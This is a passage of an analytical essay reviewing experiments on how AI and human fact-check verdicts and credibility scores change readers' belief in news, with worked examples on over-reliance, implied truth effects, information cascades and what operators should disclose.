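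ChatGPT's 18 correct "false" verdicts did not significantly lower belief in those headlines. The human checks hardly changed belief in false headlines either. Most of their benefit came from raising belief in true headlines by nearly 16 points, whereas ChatGPT confirmed three of the 20 true headlines.

Discernment gives true and false headlines equal weight, although most people see far more true ones. Suppose someone reads 1,000 headlines, 50 of them false. A model with ChatGPT's error rate would label 190 of the 950 true headlines "false". If those labels lowered belief by 12.75 points, the reader would reject about 24 true headlines they would otherwise have believed. The model would label five of the false headlines "unsure", which would add less than one false belief. In ordinary news, nearly all the harm from a model like this would come from readers disbelieving true headlines.

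### Why the human checks did better

The experiment didn't test whether readers trust people more than software. DeVerna and colleagues told participants when a check came from ChatGPT, but did not tell the other group that people had written theirs. The human-written checks were also all correct. Each first stated flatly that the claim was true or false, then described the publisher as trustworthy or unreliable and added a few supporting details. An automatic tool that was always right and equally clear might have done just as well.

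The researchers ran the ChatGPT groups in March 2023 and added the human checks a year later, when reviewers asked for them. Participants were therefore not randomly assigned to human or ChatGPT checks, although the two samples were similar in age, education and party.

Both sets of results describe unusually careful readers. The researchers hid an invented headline about the sky being yellow among the real ones, after telling participants to answer "Yes" when they reached it. In every group with usable records, between 50% and 67% of people failed this check, and the researchers excluded them. Someone skimming a news feed may give a badge less attention, and so respond less to both correct and mistaken verdicts.

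### Why the people who clicked prove nothing about clicking

In the group that could choose whether to see ChatGPT's verdict, people who opened it for a headline that ChatGPT had correctly called false were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than those who didn't. On the face of it, reading a correct verdict made people more likely to believe a false headline.

But the participants decided for themselves which checks to open. Someone who already half believes a headline may click to have it confirmed, then keep believing it whatever the result. About half of the participants opened nearly every check and the others opened only a handful, so the comparison is also partly between two types of people.

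Comparison with the control group suggests that such selection must explain nearly all of the 29-point gap. Participants in the belief group opened 54% of the checks on average. If opening a check itself raised belief in a false headline by 29 points, belief in false headlines across the whole optional group should have been about 16 points higher than in the control group. It was half a point higher in the researchers' regression, which adjusts for age and education.

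A company that compares users who open its explanations with users who don't will have the same problem. To measure the effect of the explanations, it has to choose at random which users can open them and then compare everyone in the two groups, including people who never click.

### Newer models make fewer mistakes, but readers still follow them

In PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, DeVerna called the ChatGPT version "now outdated" and cautioned that other models or more interactive settings might give different results. OpenAI no longer offers that version. A newer model with web search would leave far fewer true headlines undecided, removing one of the main weaknesses of the 2023 checks.

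*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested a GPT-5.1 chatbot with live web search on 705 Americans. Each participant rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale, asked the chatbot at least one question about each headline, and then rated it again. The chatbot had to begin with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable" and cite its sources. It labelled 80% to 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the chatbot's version and whether the headlines were true.

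Those rates probably make the model look more accurate than it is, because all of the false headlines and 38% of the true ones came from fact-checking organisations, and the chatbots had instructions to consult fact-checking sites where possible.

The table gives the average change in trust after each verdict, in points on the five-point scale.

| Headline and verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
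|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A mistaken "False" lowered trust in a true headline by about as much as a correct "True" raised it. Better models therefore give fewer harmful verdicts, but each one is no less harmful. If a chatbot called 85% of true headlines true and the other 15% false, the first experiment's figures imply that average trust in them would rise by 0.85 × 0.93 − 0.15 × 0.96, or 0.65 points. With GPT-3.5's record on true headlines (15% called true, 20% false and 65% undecided), the same experiment's figures imply a fall of 0.46 points.

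The average gain does not help a publisher whose accurate report is among the 15%. In the first experiment, a mistaken "False" also changed trust about twice as much as a mistaken "True" did, so it may do more damage when only a single article is considered.

The before-and-after design had no comparison group that rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot, so some of the change may come from being asked again or from participants guessing what the researchers expected. The chatbot also made its mistakes on headlines that were hard for it to judge, and these may differ from the rest. A randomised experiment that assigned correct and mistaken verdicts to the same headlines would give more reliable figures, though researchers would have to deceive some participants and correct them afterwards.

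#### Readers followed a chatbot whose politics they disliked

He and colleagues built two versions of the chatbot. One searched only left-leaning outlets and was told to reflect left-wing principles, and the other was its right-wing equivalent. In the first experiment, 412 people used both versions. Most recognised which way each leaned, but they still changed their ratings. The chatbots lowered trust in false headlines just as much when their politics seemed far from a participant's own.

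Politics mattered a little for true headlines. When a headline suited the reader's political opponents, a correct "True" raised trust less if the chatbot also seemed to be on their side than if it seemed more moderate. In the second experiment, 293 people chose their chatbot. Most moderates and 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one, while 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

Both versions were usually right, so this result doesn't show whether readers would notice a chatbot whose mistakes consistently helped one party. But it suggests that readers won't protect themselves by discounting a tool they see as partisan. Most users of a score would have even less chance of spotting a slant, because these participants saw a colour-coded political label on every source.

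### What "unsure" does

Undecided verdicts had significant effects on readers even though they make no claim that could be wrong, and the effects differed between experiments. In the 2023 experiment, "unsure" made people more likely to believe false headlines and about 10 points more willing to share them. With the newer chatbots, "Unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines, while trust in true ones fell in one experiment and rose slightly in the other.

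The wording may explain much of the conflict. GPT-3.5 often began by conceding that the claim was possible, then added that it had no information. A reader could easily take that as a cautious yes. The later chatbots searched the web and then opened with "Unverifiable", which looks more like a failed check. The evidence is also thin, since the 9.12-point rise in belief comes from only two headlines and could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 16 points.

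Readers may not treat "unsure" as neutral. If the march report gets no score on its first evening, a label reading "This may be true, but we have no information" could raise belief in it, while "Unverifiable" could lower it, even though both describe the same lack of evidence. Developers should test the exact words on accurate and inaccurate articles, because a phrase that makes readers rightly doubt a hoax may also make them doubt an accurate scoop.

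Some kinds of news are also likely to get more undecided verdicts than others. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 did worse on true headlines partly because they were more recent than the false ones, so the model was less likely to have seen them in training. They call this the "breaking news problem". Web search doesn't solve it when an exile newsroom is the first to report an arrest.

### A mistaken warning can taint an accurate article

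A false warning can make people doubt true information, which psychologists call the tainted truth effect. The idea comes from research on eyewitnesses, who may discard accurate details when they hear that the person who supplied those details is unreliable.

In 2017, researchers tried this with political news on 434 Americans. Participants watched a four-minute video of three speeches in Congress, read an article about the speeches and then took a 20-question memory test about the video. Some participants read an article that was entirely accurate, but half of them saw a warning that some of its information was inaccurate.

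People who read the accurate article answered roughly 72% to 76% of the questions correctly without a warning, and 68% to 70% with the false warning. The drop was about 8 points on nine of the questions, which was statistically significant, and about 5 points on the other 11, which was not. A comparison group whose article contained no useful details answered 59% correctly, so the warning removed only part of the benefit of reading accurate news. The warning also roughly doubled the share of questions on which people rejected every specific answer, from about 7% to 15%.

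Correct warnings did help. When the article contained false details, people who saw no warning picked those details as what they had seen in the video on 33% of the relevant questions, compared with 25% for people who saw the warning. This 8-point gain is about as large as the larger of the two losses from a mistaken warning. Both correct and mistaken warnings made the article seem about 0.6 points less credible on a five-point scale.

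This experiment measured memory of a video, not belief in news, but in one respect it is closer to an article-level score than the headline experiments are, because its warning applied to a whole article without identifying the faulty part. Likewise, if a flag on the march report concerns the number of arrests, the reader has no way to tell, and may also come to doubt the time, the place and the witnesses' accounts.

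### Labels can change ratings without improving judgement

Showing that a label changes what readers think does not show that it helps them. This distinction matters when interpreting *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025), in which 1,000 people rated 21 political headlines from 0 to 10 for accuracy and for how likely they were to share them. A control group saw no label. A second group saw Ground News labels describing political leaning, a third saw the same labels reversed, and a fourth saw ChatGPT's verdict of "accurate", "somewhat accurate", "unverified" or "inaccurate".

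The Ground News labels raised average perceived accuracy the most, with ChatGPT close behind, although the paper's title ranks AI first. Two other results support ranking ChatGPT first. It produced the largest rise in willingness to share, and it had similar effects on liberals, moderates and conservatives, whereas conservatives responded less to Ground News. The likes, shares and comments shown with the headlines had no significant effect, which supports the title's claim about engagement.

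The Ground News labels describe only political leaning, yet they made headlines seem more accurate. This is a warning to designers, because participants may have taken an official-looking label as a sign that someone had checked the story.

Hoq and colleagues don't report how many of the headlines were true or how often ChatGPT's verdicts were right, so we can't tell from their results whether any label helped readers tell true headlines from false ones. A label that raised the ratings of true and false headlines equally would increase average perceived accuracy, but readers would be no better at telling them apart and would believe false headlines more.

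Headlines that ChatGPT labelled "accurate" got the highest ratings and those it labelled "inaccurate" got the lowest. This suggests that individual verdicts mattered, but the two labels were on different headlines, and people would probably have rated the more plausible ones higher anyway. A fairer test compares ratings of the same headline with and without its label. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, did this with 278 people who saw no label and 244 who saw AI labels, apparently from the same experiment. The change in ratings varied a good deal between headlines and political groups.

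Overall, the presence of AI labels explained only about 0.3% of the variation in ratings after controlling for political affiliation. The labels could still have done harm, because opposite effects cancel out in an average. If a label lowers one headline's rating by two points and raises another's by two, the average stays the same even though readers now judge both headlines differently. Anyone testing a score should therefore report its effects separately for accurate and inaccurate articles, and for right, wrong and undecided verdicts.

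### When readers follow a wrong score

People over-rely on a tool most when they know little about the subject and the tool gives a persuasive reason. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge claims that other people had written, based on Wikipedia, to be hard to check. Those with no help were right 59% of the time and those who read an explanation by GPT-3.5 were right 74% of the time, though results differed greatly between claims.

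| | No help | With the AI explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the AI judged correctly | 61% right | 87% right |
| Claims the AI judged wrongly | 49% right | 35% right |

On the claims that the AI got wrong, people's judgments were less accurate than random guessing. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they don't seem to have noticed the errors. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted a source, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT.

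These figures also show why a higher average is weak evidence that a tool is safe. Correct explanations raised readers' accuracy by 26 points, and wrong ones lowered it by 14. If readers always reacted this way, the explanations would raise average accuracy as long as more than 35% of them were correct. A tool could therefore mislead readers on most of the claims they checked and still pass a test that measured only average accuracy.

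Readers may be more likely to rely too much on a score when the material is longer. In an experiment in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a document. AI explanations made them faster but less accurate because they relied on the explanations too much, and there were signs that long answers made this worse. A news article contains many more claims than a headline, so a reader has more reason to rely on the score instead of checking them.

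Readers also can't count on true arguments being more persuasive. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, and arguing against the theory had no consistent advantage. Participants rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative than the one that argued against it.

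People can learn to distrust a bad adviser, but only if they find out that it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had some people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI assistant that always argued for the right answer, and others with one that always argued for the wrong answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the good assistant 67% of the time and the bad one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the good assistant 38% of the time and the bad one 48%.

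The experiments asked about subjects such as physics and probability, and a one-line hint persuaded people much less than a conversation did, so a bare badge probably has less influence than the chatbots had. But like the participants who got no feedback, news readers almost never find out whether the advice was right. If court records confirm the forty arrests six months later, most of the people who dismissed the report because of its score will not hear about it, and they will trust the next score just as much.

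### When readers ignore a right score

Under-reliance is most likely when readers have already made up their minds. *Trump, Twitter, and truth judgments* (2024) examined the "disputed" tags that Twitter attached to Donald Trump's false claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. According to PsyPost's *Disputed tags on election misinformation can backfire among Trump supporters*, the tags made little difference to Biden voters, who already hardly believed the claims, and could backfire among Trump voters, who were the most likely to believe them.

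That is an extreme case, with a famous speaker and a claim central to party loyalty. He and colleagues note that such backfire effects are uncommon in research on corrections, and that people of all parties generally move in the right direction, even if not equally far. More often, a label that clashes with a reader's politics just has less effect. The Ground News labels, for example, raised perceived accuracy when headlines matched participants' politics, but participants discounted the labels when the headlines didn't match.

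It is less clear which readers resist a score because they think harder about it. Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy demanding thinking resisted persuasion best. In the Ground News and ChatGPT experiment, highly educated people and frequent social media users responded less to ChatGPT when rating accuracy. But the same paper describes holders of graduate degrees as more responsive to every kind of label, so it doesn't clearly show how education affects readers' responses.

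For the march report, one score could therefore produce both kinds of error. Readers abroad who know nothing about the country or the newsroom have little besides the badge to go on, so they are likely to believe a false alarm. The site's regular readers, many of them exiles with friends in the capital, would probably disregard it, and they would be right. But if the site later published an invented massacre and the score flagged it, those same readers might disregard that flag too.

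## Effects on unscored articles, on crowds and on readers' own skill

The experiments so far measured how readers react to a score or verdict on the item in front of them. A scoring tool can also affect how readers judge articles it hasn't scored, the opinion a group of readers settles on, and people's ability to judge news without the tool. An operator who tests only reactions to scored articles will miss these effects.

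### Articles without a score

When some articles carry warnings, readers may assume that someone has checked the others and found nothing wrong. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) named this effect and tested it with warnings that participants believed came from human fact-checkers.

In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines that looked like Facebook posts, half of them true and half fabricated. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on half of the fabricated headlines. The tags modestly lowered belief in the headlines that carried them and raised belief in the untagged ones, both true and false. The rise was almost a third as large as the fall, according to 1cademy's *The implied truth effect*, a set of study notes on the paper.

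That rise also did some good, because it included the 12 true headlines. Suppose each tagged headline lost three points of belief and every other headline gained one. Average belief would fall by one point for the false headlines and rise by one point for the true ones, so discernment would improve by two points. Only readers who saw an untagged false headline would be worse off, because they would believe it more.

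Pennycook and colleagues also show that a perfectly rational reader would make this inference. Suppose a reader gives a headline a 50% chance of being true and thinks that fact-checkers examine 40% of headlines and never make mistakes. That reader should expect all true headlines and 60% of false ones to appear without a warning. The chance that an unmarked headline is true is therefore 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3), or 62.5%.

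The reader's only mistake is overestimating how much gets checked. If fact-checkers actually examine 5% of headlines, 95% of the false ones appear unmarked, and this reader gives each a 62.5% chance of being true. The reader's average belief in false headlines rises from 50% to 59%, even though every warning is correct. Pennycook and colleagues think low coverage is almost certain with human fact-checkers, because inventing a story takes much less work than checking one.

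If true headlines are marked as well, readers can tell that an unmarked headline hasn't been checked. In a second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. Marking only some false headlines, this time with the word "FALSE", again made people more willing to share the unmarked ones. When some true headlines were also marked "TRUE", the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly.

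The reversal is a reason to be cautious about this remedy. If every large newspaper carries a mark of approval and the exile site's report on the march carries none, readers may trust the report less. Marks that keep unmarked fabrications from gaining trust could therefore also reduce trust in accurate articles from little-known newsrooms.

Automation could in principle close the gap in coverage. Lu, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators* that software can label everything almost at once. But a careful scorer will sometimes withhold a score. The example scorer did so for 200 articles, and ten of them (5%) were unreliable. Of the 728 articles that it scored and did not flag, three (0.4%) were unreliable. An unscored article was therefore about twelve times as likely to be unreliable as one that was scored and not flagged. If both appear without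 a badge, readers can't tell them apart.

The size of the effect is uncertain for scores, because both experiments came from one team and tested warnings on headlines, while a score out of 100 on every article gives readers different information. An operator can measure the effect by showing some users a feed with no scores and others the same feed with scores on some articles, then comparing how much the two groups believe the articles that have no score in either feed.

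### Doubt about news in general

Warnings could also have the opposite effect and make people doubt everything they read, including accurate news. In the experiment with the speeches in Congress, a general warning made even an accurate article seem less credible. Readers who see flags every day might become suspicious of unflagged articles too.

Defenders of warnings reply that the gains are larger. *Fact checks work* (Reynolds, 2024) describes work by two MIT researchers in which warnings made people less likely to believe and share misinformation, even if they distrusted fact-checkers. That shows the gain is widespread, but the finding concerns false posts and doesn't show how warnings affect belief in accurate ones.

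Whether warnings reduce belief in false articles more than in accurate ones depends heavily on the share of articles that are false. Suppose warnings lower belief in every false article by 20 percentage points and in every accurate article by one point. If 50 of 1,000 articles are false, a reader would believe 10 fewer false articles and 9.5 fewer accurate ones, so the benefit and the harm nearly cancel. If 200 are false, the reader would believe 40 fewer false articles and only eight fewer accurate ones. A side effect too small for most experiments to detect can therefore cancel the benefit for people who read mostly reliable news. This count is crude because it weights all articles equally, while believing in an invented massacre may do more harm than doubting a dozen accurate council reports.

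Warnings and checks don't always make readers more doubtful of news in general. The "Disputed" tags raised belief in unmarked true headlines, and the human checks in the 2023 ChatGPT experiment raised belief in the true headlines they confirmed. A tool that confirms accurate articles, rather than only issuing warnings, has another way to build trust.

### When readers see each other's judgements

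Suppose a news report about a march has a low score, and forty comments below it call it fake. A new reader might take the comments as forty independent opinions that agree with the score. But the commenters had all seen the score, and some may only be repeating it.

Lu and colleagues ran two experiments on this, published in 2022. In the first, 538 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, each judged ten short news stories as real or fake. The stories came from a set of 40 about COVID-19, half of them false. Participants first judged each story alone, then saw what earlier participants had decided about it and gave a final judgement, which the next person would see. This formed chains of participants, most of them 11 people long.

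One group had no AI. A second saw an AI's verdict of real or fake before making a first judgement, and a third saw it afterwards, together with the earlier participants' decisions. The AI was a simple classifier. The researchers tuned it to be right on 75% of the stories to observe the effects of its mistakes, and didn't tell participants how accurate it was.

People moved towards the AI's verdict whether it was right or wrong, and so did the majority in each chain. In a later analysis of the same data, the majority was right in about 54% of chains without AI. When the AI was right, the share was 71%, whether the verdict came before or after the first judgement. When the AI was wrong, the share was 33% if people saw the verdict first and 38% if they saw it later.

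With an AI that is right three times out of four, this averages 61% to 63%, so the groups did better overall. But on the stories the AI got wrong, other readers failed to correct it. When people saw the AI's wrong verdict together with the earlier decisions, it pulled them away from a correct first judgement even if most earlier participants had also judged the story correctly.

The AI's influence on the majority did not grow as more people joined a chain, which is evidence against a snowball effect. The verdicts also did not significantly change how willing people were to share real or false stories.

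A second experiment, with 1,098 people, added pictures to the stories and had some participants judge them without seeing anyone else's judgements. A wrong AI verdict shown at the start reduced discernment by 0.69 standard deviations among people who saw others' judgements and by 0.25 among those who didn't. Lu and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to differences between the comparison groups without AI, so it doesn't show that seeing others' judgements makes an AI's mistakes more persuasive.

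Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*, varied the AI's accuracy and added an opinion that the researchers had made up and attributed to a health expert. GPT-3.5, which was right on 80% of the health headlines, improved people's judgements overall, but a classifier that was right on 55% did not. In both cases, wrong verdicts misled people, who couldn't tell them from correct ones. The AI also influenced people more than the supposed expert did.

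These experiments used health news stories without naming their source, and they grouped participants with strangers. People may resist an AI more on subjects where they already hold strong views, and they may give more weight to friends than to strangers.

### Why agreement can add no evidence

*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain when a crowd adds information to an AI's verdict and when it only repeats that verdict. In the second case, which economists call an information cascade, everyone follows the evidence that is already public and never reveals their own impressions.

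In the model, a story is equally likely to be real or fake. Each reader forms a private impression that is right with probability q, independently of the other readers. All readers also see the same AI verdict, which is right with probability α. They judge the story one after another, and each sees the earlier judgements but not the impressions behind them.

A rational reader combines these signals by adding log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the story is real. An impression contributes ln(q / (1 − q)) and the AI's verdict contributes ln(α / (1 − α)), each with a plus sign for "real" and a minus sign for "fake". The reader judges the story real if the total is above zero.

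If α is at least as large as q, the AI's verdict counts for at least as much as one impression, so the first reader follows the AI even when their own impression points the other way. (The model assumes that the reader sides with the AI when α equals q.) The second reader knows that the first would have copied the AI in any case, so they learn nothing from the first judgement and copy the AI too. Every later reader copies the AI for the same reason.

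#### The calculation for readers who are right 70% of the time

With q = 0.7, an impression has a weight of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. The verdict of an AI with an accuracy of 0.6 has a weight of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. In this example, the AI labels the story real.

The first reader starts from +0.41. An impression of "real" raises the total to +1.25 and an impression of "fake" lowers it to −0.44, so the first judgement reveals the first reader's impression. If that judgement is "real", the public evidence is +1.25, which a single contrary impression can't outweigh, so everyone afterwards judges the story real.

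If the first reader judges the story fake, the public evidence falls to −0.44. If the second reader also judges it fake, the evidence falls to −1.29, and everyone afterwards judges the story fake. If the second reader judges it real, the evidence returns to its starting value of +0.41. From that value, the crowd overturns the AI's verdict only if the next two readers both disagree with it, but a single reader who agrees is enough to confirm it.

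When the AI is right, the first reader confirms it 70% of the time. The chance of returning to the start is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%. If a is the crowd's chance of ending up right, then a = 0.7 + 0.21a, so a = 0.7/0.79, or 88.6%. When the AI is wrong, the crowd needs two correct impressions in a row, which has a probability of 0.49. The chance of returning to the start is again 21%, so the crowd's chance of ending up right is 0.49/0.79, or 62.0%.

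The AI is right 60% of the time, so the overall figure is 0.6 × 88.6% + 0.4 × 62.0%, or about 78%. The crowd does better than either the AI or a single reader.

An AI with an accuracy of 0.72 counts for 0.94, more than a reader's own impression. If the AI rates a story real, a first reader who thinks it is fake still ends up at about +0.10 and judges it real. Everyone copies the AI, so the crowd is right 72% of the time, less often than it was with a less accurate AI.

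| AI accuracy | Weight of the AI's verdict | What the first reader does | How often the crowd ends up right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | Follows their own impression | 78% |
| 0.69 | 0.80 | Follows their own impression | 80% |
| 0.72 | 0.94 | Copies the AI | 72% |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | Copies the AI | 80% |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | Copies the AI | 90% |

An AI has to be about 81% accurate before a crowd that copies it does better than a crowd with an AI that is just under 70% accurate. Above that level, copying lowers the crowd's accuracy only slightly on average, but the crowd can no longer correct the AI. Readers overturn none of the mistakes made by the 80% accurate AI, whereas they overturned 62% of those made by the 60% accurate AI.

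#### What an outsider sees

The agreement can badly mislead someone who doesn't know how it came about. Suppose ten readers in a row judge a story real after seeing the 80% AI do so. If their judgements were independent, the odds that the story is real would be 7/3 to the tenth power, or nearly 4,800 to 1. But the only evidence is the AI's verdict, so the true odds are 4 to 1, and they would be the same with a hundred readers.

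When a platform displays "93% of readers doubt this article" next to a low score, the score itself may have caused some of that doubt. Similarly, if an operator uses reader reports as reference ratings, and readers could see the score when they filed the reports, the operator is partly checking the software against its own output, and the agreement will look better than it should.

The first reader's decision depends on how accurate they think the AI is, which may differ from its actual accuracy. If readers believe an AI is right more than 70% of the time when it is right only 55% of the time, they copy it, and the crowd is also right 55% of the time. If they treated the same AI as a weak hint, the crowd would be right 77% of the time. Making a score look more reliable than it is can therefore do more harm than showing no score.

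The opposite mistake, giving a good AI too little weight, matters less in the model. Readers who treat even a perfect AI as a weak hint are right 88.6% of the time. They do better by copying the AI once its accuracy passes 84.5%. But if accepting one of its mistakes is three times as bad as rejecting one of its correct verdicts, the AI needs an accuracy of about 94% before copying it is better.

### How real readers depart from the model

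Lu and colleagues checked the model against the data from the first COVID-19 experiment. In a pilot study, people working alone were right about 51.5% of the time, hardly better than guessing, while the AI was right 75% of the time. Fully rational readers who knew this would all have copied the AI.

The first person in a chain agreed with the AI about 65% of the time. All 11 people agreed with it in only 4% of chains when the verdict came first and 12% when it came later. On average, people gave the AI's verdict about half as much weight as their own impression, with a plausible range from a third to two thirds. By the model's standard, they trusted their own impressions far too much.

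Participants also gave the AI more weight than they gave each other. One AI verdict counted as much as the judgements of about 3.5 earlier participants when it appeared after the first judgement, and about six when it appeared before. Individuals differed widely from the average. About 46% gave their own impression much more weight than the AI's verdict, while about 20% gave the AI at least as much weight as themselves. The remaining third didn't fit clearly into either group.

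This stubbornness kept private impressions in the public record, but those impressions were barely more accurate than chance. Eleven independent guesses that are each right 51.5% of the time produce a correct majority about 54% of the time, which is what the chains without AI achieved. A crowd can keep a wrong score from misleading readers only if its members have information that the software lacks. For the march report, those people would be the exile site's regular readers with friends in the capital, and a comment from one of them is more useful than many votes.

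The model also assumes that readers make independent mistakes. In the experiment, agreement with the AI ranged from 12% on one story to 100% on another, a much wider spread than chance would produce. People seem to have shared hunches about particular stories, and shared hunches make a majority less informative even without an AI.

In the 2025 experiments, people discounted other participants' opinions when most of those participants agreed with the AI, as if they suspected that the AI had influenced them. The discount was small, so it offers only partial protection.

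#### Giving different readers different verdicts

Crowds may judge articles more accurately if readers see separate AI predictions instead of the same verdict. Lu and colleagues simulated crowds of 60 readers in which each reader saw a separate prediction, with its own chance of being wrong. In a mixed crowd, where 60% of readers gave the AI too little weight and 40% gave it too much, separate predictions raised the crowd's accuracy from 85% to 99% with a strong AI and from 77% to 88% with a weak one. When the strong AI's shared verdict was wrong, the crowd reached the right answer 19% of the time, compared with 99% when each reader saw a separate prediction instead.

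Those gains depend on the separate predictions having independent errors, but real language models tend to make the same mistakes, as their ratings of news sites suggest. Three groups of readers using three different models could then all see the same error, and may take each other's agreement as confirmation.

Varying the verdict between readers also means knowingly showing some of them a worse one, and the publisher of the march report could fairly ask why the same article is "reliable" on one screen and "unreliable" on another. Showing every reader the verdicts of several models, and noting any disagreement, might be more acceptable, but everyone would then share the same evidence again, so the simulated benefit would not apply.

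Another proposal is to call in an expert when a crowd takes unusually long to settle, because crowds settle more slowly when the AI is wrong. But in the model, with q = 0.7 and a weak AI, a crowd settles after an average of 1.6 judgements when the AI is right and 2.2 when it is wrong, a difference that is hard to spot on a single story. The method fails when readers copy the AI at once, because the crowd then never takes long to settle. In the mixed crowd with a strong AI, slow agreement triggered a review in only 13% of cases.

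### Whether readers lose the skill of judging news

Someone who checks the score before thinking about an article gets less practice at judging articles. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) looked for such an effect over four weeks at the MIT Media Lab, but they studied conversations with a chatbot, which demand much more of the reader than a score badge does.

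Participants took part in three sessions, two weeks apart. In each, they judged four news headlines with images, two real and two fabricated, and discussed them with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o and could search the web. The chatbot tried to persuade them of the right answer in up to nine rounds. They then judged the same items again and, finally, new items alone. The researchers had tested the chatbot on 55 items beforehand and dropped the six it got wrong, so participants learned from an unusually reliable assistant.

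With the chatbot's help, accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points. When participants judged new items without help at the end of the session, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all of the decline was on fabricated items, while accuracy on real ones stayed about the same. Participants had become more willing to accept fabrications rather than more sceptical in general.

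The 15.3-point difference compares accuracy straight after a conversation with the chatbot in the first session and in the last, so it doesn't show the effect of a month's use compared with never having used it. A better test of lasting skill is how people did at the start of a session, two weeks after they had last used the chatbot. By that measure, accuracy fell by 6.8 points between week 0 and week 4, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7. The chatbot evidently didn't teach people much, but it is much less certain that it made them worse.

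The decline could have other causes. No group did the same tasks for a month without AI, so boredom could have produced it, particularly as the unaided items came at the end of a 40-minute session. The whole study used only 49 items, so the last ones may have been harder. Of the 105 people who started, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks, which left 67. The fabricated items had AI-generated images, so part of the task was spotting fake pictures, which is a different skill from weighing the sources in an article.

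Participants' impressions of their own progress were unreliable. Rani and colleagues classed 27% of them as initial sceptics who came to feel that the AI was teaching them, although the group as a whole showed no improvement. An operator will therefore learn little by asking users whether a score has made them better at judging news.

Other research has found mixed effects. Rani and colleagues cite a study in which doctors who had used AI to detect cancer became worse at detecting it on their own. But the 2022 paper on credibility indicators cites evidence that warning labels can improve people's ability to tell true from false in the long term, especially when people see the label after making their own judgement.

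The kind of help may also matter. In the MIT study, people whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to do better on fabricated items afterwards, though they did slightly worse during the conversation. This is weak evidence, because the study tested many conversational habits and did not assign any of them at random.

An operator could find out how a particular score affects readers' own skill by giving it to a random half of new users for a few months, then asking all of them to judge the same new articles without it. The test should include the kinds of article for which the tool withholds a score, such as the march report on its first evening, when only one newsroom has the story. Readers have to judge those articles on their own.

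## Deciding what readers must be told

Readers can't question a badge the way they could question a friend who warned them about an article. The argument that operators must therefore disclose how their scores work has three premises.

1. A credibility score changes what readers believe.
2. Readers can't judge how much a score is worth by looking at it.
3. Anyone who changes people's beliefs in this way owes them the means to judge whether to rely on it.

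The first two are claims of fact. The third is a moral claim, and it also determines how much an operator has to disclose.

### Testing the premises

The chatbot experiments showed that worded verdicts change beliefs, but a bare percentage may do less. In *User Experience Design for Automatic Credibility Assessment of News Content About COVID-19*, Schulz, Rauenbusch and colleagues (2022) surveyed 50 people in Germany who saw a news article and then a credibility score of 83%. Most said the score hadn't influenced their own assessment. But they rated the article only before seeing the score, so this finding relies on their own reports, which may be wrong.

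Operators can't take much comfort from this doubt anyway. If a score changes nobody's mind, there is little reason to show it.

The same survey supports the second premise. When asked what a score of 83% meant, 43% of participants chose credible or very credible, 40% chose partly credible and 17% thought the article was not credible. The researchers had made up the score because they wanted a high one next to an article that some readers might take for fake news. Nothing on the screen could have shown participants that no software had assessed the article.

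Even a genuine score can mislead readers about what it covers. *TRACE* (2025) presents a system for rating the reliability of web content that gives every BBC article the same score, 0.9. Someone who sees 0.9 beside both a careful BBC report and a careless one can't tell that the system didn't score the two articles individually.

Readers can judge a product they don't understand indirectly. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill gives the example of shoppers who know little about computers but can compare specifications, brands and guarantees. Most credibility scorers come with no specification or guarantee to compare. The number of people who trust a product is much weaker evidence, as O'Neill points out with an advertisement claiming that 50,000 biscuit buyers can't be wrong, so a popular extension may still have a bad scorer.

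The third premise needs the words "in this way" because people change each other's beliefs all the time without having to disclose how often they are wrong. When a friend gives advice, we know the friend's record and can ask for an explanation. An operator, by contrast, reaches thousands of strangers, presents its advice as a measurement and may harm a publisher who never agreed to take part. Those differences justify asking more of the operator.

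People can also rely sensibly on a tool they don't understand, such as a thermometer. *Beyond transparency* (2025) contrasts two views of what justifies believing an algorithm's output. On one view, the justification is how the algorithm gets from input to output. On the other, called computational reliabilism, it is evidence that the algorithm is reliable. If reliabilism is right, operators can tell readers less about how a scoring system works, but they must still tell them how accurate its scores have been. Most people have seen that thermometers work, whereas news readers almost never learn whether a score was right.

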